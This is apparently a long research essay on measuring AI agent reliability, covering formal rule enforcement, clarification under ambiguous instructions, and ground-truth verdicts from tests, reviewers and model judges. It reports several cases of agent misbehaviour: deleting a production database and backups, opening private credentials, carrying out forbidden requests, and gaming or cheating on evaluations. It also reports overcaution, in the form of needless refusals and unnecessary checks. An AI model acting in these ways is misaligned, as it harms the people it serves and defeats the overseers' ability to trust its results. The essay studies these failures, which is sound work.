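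Adding the earlier choice to the state solves this problem. A reward machine does this by having a different stage for each choice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the related point that Abel and colleagues' result applies to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. The result is therefore a limit on rewards without enough memory, not on formal specifications in general.

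The limit also appears outside contrived examples. When Abel and colleagues drew random tasks for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, at least some of the tasks could not be expressed as a reward in nearly every setting. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For the billing project, the algorithm would need a list of acceptable policies or a ranking as input, and the company has neither.

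### Rules for language-model agents

Recent specifications for language-model agents mostly describe procedures the agent must follow. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote rules by hand from the shop and airline policies in τ-bench. For example, the agent must identify a customer before it opens an order, and it may send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. Xiao and colleagues had a language model draft rules from policy documents, then translated the formulas back into ordinary language for people to review. Anand and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write the formulas, along with labelled test runs to expose errors in them. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) generated rules automatically from reference runs of artificial workflows, but they say that experts would have to write the rules for real use.

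All four systems can check a proposed tool call before it runs and block it if it breaks a rule. The table gives some of their results.

| Study | Test and agent | Measure | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | τ-bench airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Followed every rule | 70% | 100% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Same | Followed every rule and completed the task | 42% | 44% |
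| Xiao and colleagues | SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blocked forbidden requests | 32% | 98% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Same | Completed permitted requests | 91% | 90% |
| Anand and colleagues | Adapted τ²-bench airline, GPT-5.4 mini | pass^5 | 34% | 61% |
| Anand and colleagues | Same, Claude Haiku 4.5 | pass^5 | 55% | 64% |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Artificial workflows, Gemma-4-31B | Weighted share of rules followed | 79% | 96% |
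| Elkoussy and Perez | Same, Qwen3-Next-80B | Weighted share of rules followed | 87% | 83% |

Software that refuses every rule-breaking call will naturally produce high compliance, so the figures of 98% and 100% are not very surprising. The small drop in task completion is more interesting. The 32% for SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures, is also a weak baseline because that agent was not given the procedures. With the procedures in its prompt, the agent blocked 94% of forbidden requests but completed only 64% of permitted ones. Compared with that result, enforcement mainly prevented needless refusals.

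Temporal logic can also help to grade runs afterwards. Alamdari and colleagues used language models to label which propositions were true at each step, and an LTL program to reason about their order. Even with small models as labellers, this method found violations more accurately than the largest models judging whole logs alone. In a separate test, models had to decide whether one event ever followed another. Smaller models became less accurate when the events were about ten steps apart, and frontier models also did worse once the rule was more complex. These results are a good reason not to rely on a model alone to judge a very long trajectory.

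However, Alamdari and colleagues took their correct answers from the same LTL program, given perfect labels. Their experiment therefore measures how well each method applies the formulas, and can't show whether the formulas match what people meant.

### Observing the facts

A guarantee about a formula applies to the real project only if software can observe the formula's propositions. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when their monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula. The proof assumes a labeller that makes no mistakes and misses no relevant facts. The definition of a reward machine in *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) likewise assumes that the agent can detect the events.

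This is usually reasonable for a refund or a deployment, because the tool call is in the log. Free text is harder. Anand and colleagues used a language model to turn it into labels, and found that open-weight models struggled to do this without extra training.

"Easier to maintain" does not meet this premise, because on day 14 nobody has modified the new code. A language model could read the code and label it "maintainable", but this would be a prediction, and the formula would add nothing to the model's opinion. The company could instead specify something observable, such as "no file is longer than 500 lines". But the agent that split one enormous file into forty modules might well satisfy that rule, even though the maintainers voted against its work.

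### Capturing the intent

A formula can also be precise and observable but still wrong. Elkoussy and Perez wanted agents to answer questions about code from evidence instead of memory. Their formula requires every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. An agent that refuses to answer mentions none of these, so it satisfies the formula. When the researchers told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from evidence or refuse, the share of its answers that satisfied the formula rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. About three quarters of those answers were incorrect, and most of the increase came from refusals.

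The refund rule has a similar flaw, because a billing system that charges every customer twice and then refunds them all satisfies it. Small differences between operators also matter. "No outage before completion" could mean that the agent must finish and no outage may come first, as in the formula with U. It could also mean only that no outage may come first, so an agent that never finishes can satisfy it. Logicians write this weaker version with W, for "weak until".

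Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between their formulas and the test runs is only some evidence that the formulas capture the manual, and that human experts also find this work difficult. Kamath and colleagues had more encouraging results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for τ-bench's shop. A small agent completed 42% of the tasks with these rules, the same as with the handwritten ones, although Claude tended to add unnecessary checks. But Claude was working from a clear policy document for a narrow job. If the people who commissioned the work want different things, someone must choose between their goals before anyone can write a formula.

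A specification also needs to reflect how much each rule matters. Xiao and colleagues rescored runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench whose grader checks only the final database. Claude 3.7's pass^4 was between 25% and 60% in the three domains, but it fell to 0% in all of them when every run also had to follow all the rules. Much of the drop probably comes from one fairly harmless violation. In 97–99% of its passing runs, Claude 3.7 combined a message to the user with a tool call, which the rules forbid.

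### Trusting the model of the environment

Probabilistic requirements and proofs about plans also depend on a model of the agent's environment. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs to estimate the probability of unsafe behaviour. The estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling of runs. But the chain contains only states from the recorded runs, and the guarantee assumes that future runs come from the same process. If the company recorded its runs between February and November, the chain has no state for the annual renewals in January, so it would give no warning of the double charges that the altered discount rule causes then.

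The chain can also leave out how task length affects the agent's error rate. Zhao's models made more errors on the same 24 steps when those steps were part of a longer task, so a chain learned from short tasks would underestimate the error rate on long ones.

Xiao and colleagues handle part of this problem by separating assumptions about the environment from the agent's guarantees. A contract has the form A → G, which means that if the environment meets assumption A, the agent must meet guarantee G. If the assumption fails, the agent can't break the contract. This is a fair way to assign blame, but it can make the agent look more reliable than it is for the company. For example, if the payment service wrongly reports that a charge failed and the agent's code charges the card again, the customer pays twice even though the agent may have kept its contract.

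### How much the constraints cover

Defenders of formal methods can reply that a company doesn't need to formalise the whole goal. "Easier to maintain" may be hard to specify formally, but the company can cover much of "without disrupting customers" with rules against outages, double charges and unapproved price changes, and leave the rest to other graders. *U-Define* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining formal verification with evaluation by language models to check plans against users' hard and soft constraints.

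This is a good reply because the constraints often cover the most damaging failures. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 shop tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without enforcement and never with it.

But avoiding forbidden actions is only part of reliability. With enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed every rule on τ-bench's ordinary tasks, yet it completed only 80% of the shop tasks and 44% of the airline tasks. More than half of its airline runs failed without breaking a rule, though invalid tasks may have caused some of those failures. GPT-5 had similar results, at 74% and 43%.

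An agent can also follow the procedure and get the wrong answer, or get the right answer without following the procedure. In Elkoussy and Perez's workflows, without enforcement, Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 87% but gave the right answer only 43% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a compliance score of 74% and was right 94% of the time.

Constraints cover more of an agent's reliability when its job is mostly following a procedure, such as deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund. They cover less of it in the billing project. Suppose enforcing the constraints had prevented every outage and double charge at the ten companies, but costs still fell at only six. The agent would be 100% reliable by the constraints and 60% reliable by the year's costs, and no further rule about outages or refunds would identify the four companies where costs didn't fall.

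## Instructions that allow more than one reading

A company that asks for an "easier to maintain" billing system might want each change to take fewer hours, or it might want new engineers to learn the system quickly. Work that satisfies one reading may fail the other, so an agent's reliability depends on which reading counts, and the agent may not know which one does.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Users often leave out a detail. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted gaps in 300 programming and database tasks to see whether agents would ask about them. About 42% of the gaps were missing information, such as the value a program should fall back on when it can't read its input. Another 36% came from requests with several valid interpretations, such as "countries in the Middle East".

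The other 22% were contradictions. One specification required the software to preserve attribution in referral links and also to sanitise them, with no rule about which mattered more. To resolve a conflict like this, the agent needs a priority rather than an extra fact. If the aims belong to different people, asking them may not settle which comes first. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to a machine that serves several people, and that those people may have a reason to misstate what they want.

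Vague standards, such as "good enough" or "fast", are usually easier to handle because an agent can satisfy every plausible reading by meeting the strictest. If a user wants a page to load fast, the limit might be one second or three, but a page that loads in one second meets both. Meeting the strictest reading may take much more work than the user wanted, though.

Finally, the user may not have decided what they want. The maintainers who voted against the forty small modules and later got used to them had no settled view of what makes a system maintainable for the agent to discover. HiL-Bench excludes such cases because it requires every gap to have a single correct resolution.

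### Success under each reading

Suppose an instruction has readings g₁, …, g_m. Let wᵢ be the probability that the user means gᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let pᵢ be the probability that a run succeeds if the user means gᵢ. Two definitions of reliability are then

R_average = Σ wᵢpᵢ and R_worst = min pᵢ.

For example, a company tells an agent to "clean up the old discount rules". There is a 0.6 probability that the company wants the expired rules deleted, a 0.3 probability that it wants them rewritten in a new format, and a 0.1 probability that it wants them moved to an archive. No run can satisfy more than one of these readings. The agent always chooses deletion and does it correctly 95% of the time. Its average reliability across the readings is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and its reliability under the worst reading is 0.

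Repeated runs don't behave as the 0.57 suggests. The company means the same thing every time, so the probability that *k* runs all succeed is

Σ wᵢpᵢ^k,

which for eight runs is 0.6 × 0.95⁸, or about 0.40. Treating the runs as independent would give 0.57⁸, or about 0.01. The same mistake makes retries look far too useful. It puts the chance of at least one success in eight runs above 99%, when the true figure is 60%, because a company that wanted an archive will never get one from this agent.

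All eight runs delete the rules, but their agreement is not evidence that the company wanted them deleted. The agent's outcome consistency score is 0.81 if the company wanted the rules deleted and a perfect 1 if it wanted anything else. Prompt robustness scores don't reveal the problem either, because they compare different wordings of one reading.

### Average, worst case or asking

The weighted average suits a business that serves many customers, because it predicts the share who will be satisfied, provided the weights match what customers mean. In the example, customers who want deletion have a 95% chance of success and the others have none, so the 57% average is wrong for every individual customer. The average also counts all failures equally, although deleting rules that the company wanted to archive is much worse than archiving rules that it wanted to delete.

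When mistakes are irreversible, scoring an agent by its worst case has more appeal than averaging, because a good average does not make up for a severe loss. The worst case also needs no weights. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

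An agent that always picks the same one of several incompatible readings has a worst-case success rate of 0, however likely that reading is. If the agent doesn't ask which reading is meant, its best strategy by this measure is to choose among the three at random. Each reading then has a success rate of 32%, and the average falls from 57% to 32%. The worst case also depends on which readings the evaluator thinks of. If someone suggests that "clean up" could mean abolishing all discounts, a good agent's worst case falls to 0. Ruling out far-fetched readings requires a minimum weight, so the worst-case measure still needs weights.

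The third definition lets the agent ask the company which reading it meant. Suppose the company always answers truthfully, the agent can carry out any of the three readings 95% of the time, and asking reduces the value of the run by *c*, a fraction of the value of a successful run. Asking is then worth 0.95 − *c* and deleting without asking is worth 0.57, so the agent should ask if *c* is below 0.38. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule, known as the value-of-information rule, to language-model agents by weighing the expected gain from a question against the user's effort.

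| Agent | Average | Worst case | Questions per run | Average minus cost, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Picks a reading at random | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Asks in one run in five, otherwise deletes | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Always asks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 |

Asking questions improves both the average and the worst case, so this is the most attractive definition when somebody is available to answer. But the last column is no longer a probability of success, and it depends on an arbitrary penalty for asking. An evaluator would do better to report the success rate and the number of questions separately, and let each buyer decide how much interruptions matter.

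### Assistance games

The standard formal model of an agent that is unsure of its goal is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined for a human and a robot. Both act in a shared environment, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state *s*, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, but both know the probability distribution from which it comes. In the discount example, θ is the company's reading and the distribution is the set of weights. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so questions and explanations need no special rule.

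The robot learns about θ from what the human does. After a message *m*, its new weight on each reading is proportional to the old weight times the probability of that message under the reading:

w′ᵢ ∝ wᵢ P(m | gᵢ).

Suppose the company mentions that auditors are coming in March, and a company that wants an archive is eight times as likely to mention this as one that wants either of the other readings. The weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.35, 0.18 and 0.47. Archiving is now the best guess, but it succeeds only 45% of the time, while the earlier best guess succeeded 57% of the time. Asking is therefore more valuable than it was before the remark, and the agent should now ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.50.

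*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on this model. A language model proposes several readings and scores how well each fits the conversation. The agent then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how well it could act after each answer. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting immediately. On household tasks with a simulated user, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

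The model also covers users who correct the agent after it acts. When corrections took little effort, asking a question was often no better than trying something and being corrected. This seems right for a draft email, but in a two-week rewrite of a billing system, the correction arrives after two weeks of work.

### Whether agents ask

Agents clearly do better when they can get answers to their questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten detailed descriptions of 500 software bugs until important details were missing. Agents worked from the full description, from the short one, or from the short one with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full version. Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to the short description alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own success rate with full descriptions,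 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

Some of this gain came from help with the work rather than clarification of the goal, because the simulated user could also say which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 67% of bugs when it got that information and 61% when it didn't.

The 2024 and 2025 models in that study rarely asked questions unless prompted to. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents either the full or the short description and told them that asking was critical to success. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished the two kinds of description 89% of the time, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question.

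Newer agents do much better on tasks that require asking for clarification. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents almost never passed without asking, and told agents that a knowledgeable person was available. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the programming tasks in at least one of three runs, or about 24% overall. In early December, Scale Labs' leaderboard for the same benchmark, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%. Opus 4.6 had also risen, from about 24% to 38%, so changes in the testing probably explain some of the improvement, but not most of it.

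These appear to be pass@3 scores, so an agent that asks the right questions in one run and guesses in the other two gets full credit.

The timing of clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 task variants and supplied it at fixed points during the run. On one set of tool-use tasks, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through gave a pass@3 of 0.78, compared with 0.40 when it was never supplied. Supplying it at 30% gave 0.50, and by 70% it made no difference. Missing information about data sources still helped somewhat until about halfway through. The summary's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is too strong, because in the paper's own software tasks, supplying missing constraints at 90% still raised pass@3 from 0.56 to 0.68.

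Many gaps in an agent's instructions become visible only during the work, so it can't ask about everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a database task's description without access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. An agent on a long project therefore needs to do some low-effort exploration before it commits to an approach, then ask about the goal while the answer can still change its plan.

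### What happens when they guess

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared complete and incomplete versions of 48 tasks, using 20 combinations of model and harness and three runs of each. A run "completed" the task if it did the required work, and "succeeded" if it also obeyed every rule in the complete version, including rules the agent never saw.

| Version of the instruction | Completed | Succeeded | Completed in all three runs | Succeeded in all three runs |
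|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 10.8% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 15.9% | 14.2% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 33.7% | 59.9% | 23.5% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 0.0% |

In the last row, agents without the rules behaved much like the agent that always deletes. They finished the work as consistently as they did with complete instructions, but never acceptably. Whether an agent should fail for breaking an unstated rule is debatable, but many of the violations involved opening private profiles or stored credentials, which a careful employee might avoid without being told.

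Agents were less consistent when the goal was ambiguous. They succeeded at least once in 40% of cases but every time in only 11%. Disagreement between runs can therefore be a useful sign that an instruction is unclear, but agreement doesn't show that it is clear.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that asked with the agent's average result on the complete version. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, overtaking the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. Agents seem to notice a missing detail more readily than a vague phrase. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that phrases such as "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could prompt a question. In Huang and colleagues'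 estimate, success with missing rules was still only 3.2%, because agents seldom ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect.

Agents should be more careful when a wrong guess would do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested whether they are, using 32 versions of each of 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch. The versions varied in how clearly the instruction identified the target and how much harm a mistake could cause. When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when the reference was vaguest. Yet agents acted almost as often when the potential damage was large (64.0% of runs) as when it was small (65.5%). An agent following the value-of-information rule would have asked much more often in the dangerous cases.

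The software around the model also affects whether it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 11% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option, though they didn't test this.

Pass/fail scoring fits these results badly, because a run can end with the agent asking a sensible question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, separates agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives no credit for a warning that comes after a consequential action. Stating an assumption and proceeding is a reasonable compromise when the user can reverse the work, but it offers little protection if the next step is to delete something.

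### When the weights are unknown

One objection is that nobody knows the weights. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that both players know them, as is usual in assistance games. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that a trustworthy distribution may not be available, and use a language model's scores instead. If the model never proposes archiving, the agent gives that option no weight and has no reason to ask about it.

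Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by scoring against only one reading, the one in the original task. Pu and colleagues noticed that this can be unfair. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has followed the new instruction. They therefore removed variants in which every run reached the same "wrong" outcome and a language model judged that this outcome satisfied the new wording. This is sensible for a test of missing information, but it also removes cases in which agents consistently choose another reasonable reading.

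For a narrow, repeated job, an evaluator can estimate the weight of each reading by asking past users what they meant. The answers apply only to similar users, since a company expecting auditors will mean "archive" more often than most. For a one-off project there may be no comparable users, in which case the weights are somebody's judgement.

The objection is stronger against a single reliability figure than against a decision to ask. If the evaluator knows only that the weight on deletion, *w*, is between 0.4 and 0.8, the reliability of the agent that always deletes is between 0.38 and 0.76, and the evaluator should report that range. Asking improves success by 0.95 × (1 − *w*), which is at least 0.19, so if the evaluator deducts 0.1 for a question, the agent should ask at any weight in that range. The agent should also allow an answer that isn't on its list, because the company may want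 something the agent hasn't thought of.

### When no reading was fixed beforehand

Any method of weighting the possible readings assumes that the user means something definite. The assistance game assumes this too, since its reward parameter θ never changes and the human knows it from the start. A user who hasn't decided what they want can still answer a question, but the answer may be a guess about what they will like.

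Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserBench*, come closest to testing this. They observe that people often make requests before fully forming their goals, and their simulated travellers reveal preferences gradually and indirectly. For example, one says their schedule is tightly packed instead of asking for a direct flight. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, gave answers that met every preference only 20% of the time on average. But the travellers' preferences are fixed before the conversation starts, so the benchmark measures how well agents discover goals, not how well they help people form them.

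Showing the user several results can help in both cases. When Qian and colleagues let models offer several options and scored only the best, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71. This scoring is generous because the user still has to find the good option. Building three billing systems for a company to compare would also take an agent a lot of work.

Whether the user likes the finished work is also a flawed test, because the work may have shaped what the user likes. If the agent shows the maintainers only a design with forty modules, they may come to define maintainability by that design. They might have approved a quite different design from another agent, so their approval would not show that either agent had met a goal they already held.

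It is more useful to divide the project at the point where the user commits to a goal. The agent could first rewrite one small part of the billing system in two styles, and the maintainers could try a real change in each before choosing. An evaluator can then measure how often projects reach an agreed goal within a set time, and the agents' success rate on the projects that do. An agent could raise this success rate by steering users towards easy goals, so the evaluator would also need to record what the users gave up.

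## What counts as the true verdict

Even after the company has settled what it means by "easier to maintain", its staff may disagree about whether the agent's work fits that description. To measure how often a grader is wrong, an evaluator needs a ground truth, which is a verdict to compare the grader's verdict with. This could be the result of a fixed test, the consensus of an expert panel, the requester's decision on whether to accept the work, or the judgement an informed person would reach given enough time and help.

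### Four accounts of the billing project

Everybody can see in advance what a fixed test requires. It gives the same verdict on the same work whenever it is run, so agents tested months apart can still be compared. An agent also can't argue its way to a better verdict. On a narrow job, the test may cover everything the customer cares about.

But people who fix a broken test are relying on some idea of success other than passing it. In one version of the billing story, two tests failed because they checked the old wording of an error message, and the maintainers corrected the tests. If success meant only passing the tests, the agent would have failed and there would have been nothing to correct.

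Experts can apply standards that nobody wrote down. A maintainer may notice that a fix will break as soon as someone adds a price plan, and several maintainers are less likely than one to miss such a problem. The four maintainers are the natural panel for the billing system, but they voted against the forty small modules partly because they knew their way around the old file. Outside experts wouldn't have had that attachment, but they also wouldn't know which changes the company makes every month, so they might praise a design that makes the most common one harder.

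The person who asked should decide more because they have the authority to than because they know best. If a company wants its invoices in an ugly typeface, an agent that uses it hasn't failed, even if a typographer would object. The person who asked also usually knows what they meant by the instruction. The drawback is that people accept work they don't understand. If the manager who commissioned the project can't read code and decides after watching a demonstration on day 14, they would accept the version with the altered discount rule and regret it in January.

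The informed judge is a hypothetical person who has read all the code, run every useful check, listened to the maintainers and the manager, and taken as long as necessary. This account explains why people overrule the other three verdicts. Maintainers correct a bad test, a panel member changes their mind when a colleague points something out, and a manager withdraws acceptance after learning about the discounts. Each of them moves towards the verdict a better-informed person would have given. But nobody can consult this judge, "as long as necessary" has no obvious limit, and two equally well-informed judges might still want different things.

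The table applies the four accounts to the three versions of the billing story.

| What the agent did | Fixed test | Maintainers' panel | Manager | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split one file into forty modules | Pass | Fail | Pass | Probably pass |
| Altered the discount rule for renewals | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Improved an error message that two tests check | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

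No two columns match. The manager agrees with the informed judge twice, but only because the manager accepts everything. The informed judge can find the altered rule on day 14 without waiting for January, but cannot know whether the company will expand abroad. An ideal verdict on the work can therefore differ from one based on the year's costs.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which gives names to two ways an evaluation can go wrong. It calls an evaluation rigorous if and only if both of these equivalences hold:

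- Task validity: the agent has the target capability ⇔ it succeeds at the task.
- Outcome validity: the agent succeeds at the task ⇔ the evaluation gives a positive result.

The agents that found GAIA's answers on the web exposed a failure of task validity, because they answered correctly without the ability to work the answers out. The tests that rejected an improved error message violated outcome validity, because good work got a negative result. According to the checklist, outcome validity is hard to achieve with agents because their output is often unstructured and can't be judged by a simple comparison with a stored answer.

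*Automating ML for Science* (2026) is an example of the checklist in practice. Its agents try to improve on published machine-learning results in science. A pilot study had exposed shortcuts, so the final version keeps the held-out test data away from the agent. A separate agent computes every score with the standard evaluator instead of the first agent's own code. An auditing agent, which the researchers checked against human judgement, reads each trajectory for signs of gaming. These sensible precautions are possible because each benchmark already has an accepted metric.

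The billing project has no such metric, and both equivalences depend on what "succeeds at the task" means. If the company defines success as passing its tests, outcome validity is perfect by definition, and the altered discount rule is a problem of task validity, because an agent can pass without being able to rewrite a billing system safely. If the company defines success by the informed judge's verdict, the altered rule is a failure of outcome validity. The checklist is useful for finding a fault only after somebody has chosen an account of success.

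### Tests against reviewers

Whether the choice matters in practice depends on how often the accounts disagree. In software they disagree a lot.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed hidden tests written by the original human developers 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and found that none could go into the project without substantial extra work.

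Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the headline result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half of all test-passing submissions were good enough, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in sixteen. The details are more informative than the count. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task took a maintainer. By this measure, the agent had done much of the work even though all four submissions were rejected.

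The reviewers in that study worked for METR, not for the projects. In a larger study published in March 2026 (METR, 2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that is graded by running a project's tests on the agent's change. The maintainers reviewed the changes much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

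METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that as the highest score anyone could expect and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. On average, acceptance was 35 points below the SWE-bench score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

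Errors in the other direction seem to be much rarer. The maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue.

Part of this gap depends on which account of success one prefers. The maintainers rejected some changes for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, and a defender of fixed tests can fairly reply that resolving the issue didn't require concise or conventional code. But they rejected others for not fixing the issue or for breaking something else. Those changes failed on any sensible account of success, including the one the tests were supposed to measure.

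METR doesn't call this a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. But the agents also didn't have to write tests, which made the review easier than a real one. It's less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappears when METR includes only the models that were the best of their time.

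One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the test. Cognition, which makes coding agents, published the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours building its tasks and wrote rubrics covering six dimensions of quality, including whether a change would break existing behaviour. This brings the fixed test closer to the panel's verdict, though a rubric covers only the objections its writers thought of.

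Even a test that agrees with reviewers on honest work can give badly wrong verdicts when agents exploit it. eWeek (2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts classed as cheating count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

### Experts and model judges

Reviewers may be a better standard than tests, but they also disagree with one another. OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, measured this disagreement. Experienced members of each occupation compared work by models and human professionals without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and a language model used as an automatic grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time.

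The gap between the automatic grader and a second expert is larger than it looks, because a grader that tossed a coin would agree with an expert about half the time. Experts are 21 points better than chance and the automatic grader is 16 points better, so it loses about a quarter of what a second expert would add. That may be good enough for comparing two versions of an agent during development, but it's a weak basis for saying that a particular report is acceptable.

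GDPval's graders look at a finished document or spreadsheet. A judge of long agent work may also have to find one bad action among thousands. Experiments by Alamdari and colleagues suggest that even large models do this unreliably when they read whole logs.

Technical details such as a length limit can also make a model look like a worse judge than it is. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) had models rate critiques of philosophical arguments, with a limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer. Almost all answers from Google's Gemma models fitted, but Qwen3.8-27B usually ran out of space while it was still reasoning. The researchers therefore ran Qwen again on a smaller set with four times the limit. Under the original limit, Qwen's result would have depended more on the length of its answers than on the quality of its judgement.

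### METR's judgement tasks

Researchers can check a model judge against an answer key on tasks that have one. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, goes beyond such tasks to work that is mostly judgement. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article describes two examples.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR employees considered none of them useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both results can be true because the bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. Readers need both to see that the models have improved but have not yet produced designs METR considers useful.

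METR's researchers were both the expert panel and the customer. They know what a good evaluation looks like and would run it themselves, so the experts could not approve a design that the customer can't use. This also ties the verdict to METR's own needs. A company testing customer-service agents might want a design that METR has no use for.

In the other example, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task is probably *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA), which METR (2026) had also used in September to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built LMCA for questions that have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for settling them, such as whether people have free will (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026).

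Because the correct answers are missing, experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. They can tell that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if its target covers only finite cases, without knowing whether utilitarianism is correct. Each item in the dataset is a short position and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on how central the point it attacks is, how much it weakens that point, whether its claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant and whether it sticks to one issue. They then give it an overall score.

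One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

A strong critique of the argument is that premise 2 brings in the moral claim, since it implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. They gave 0, 0 and 0.05 to the tempting critique that premise 1 already contains a moral claim, because premise 1 only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 rated the tempting critique 0.9. So experts can agree almost completely about an argument in a field where they have settled very few of the big questions, and a model can be confidently wrong about it.

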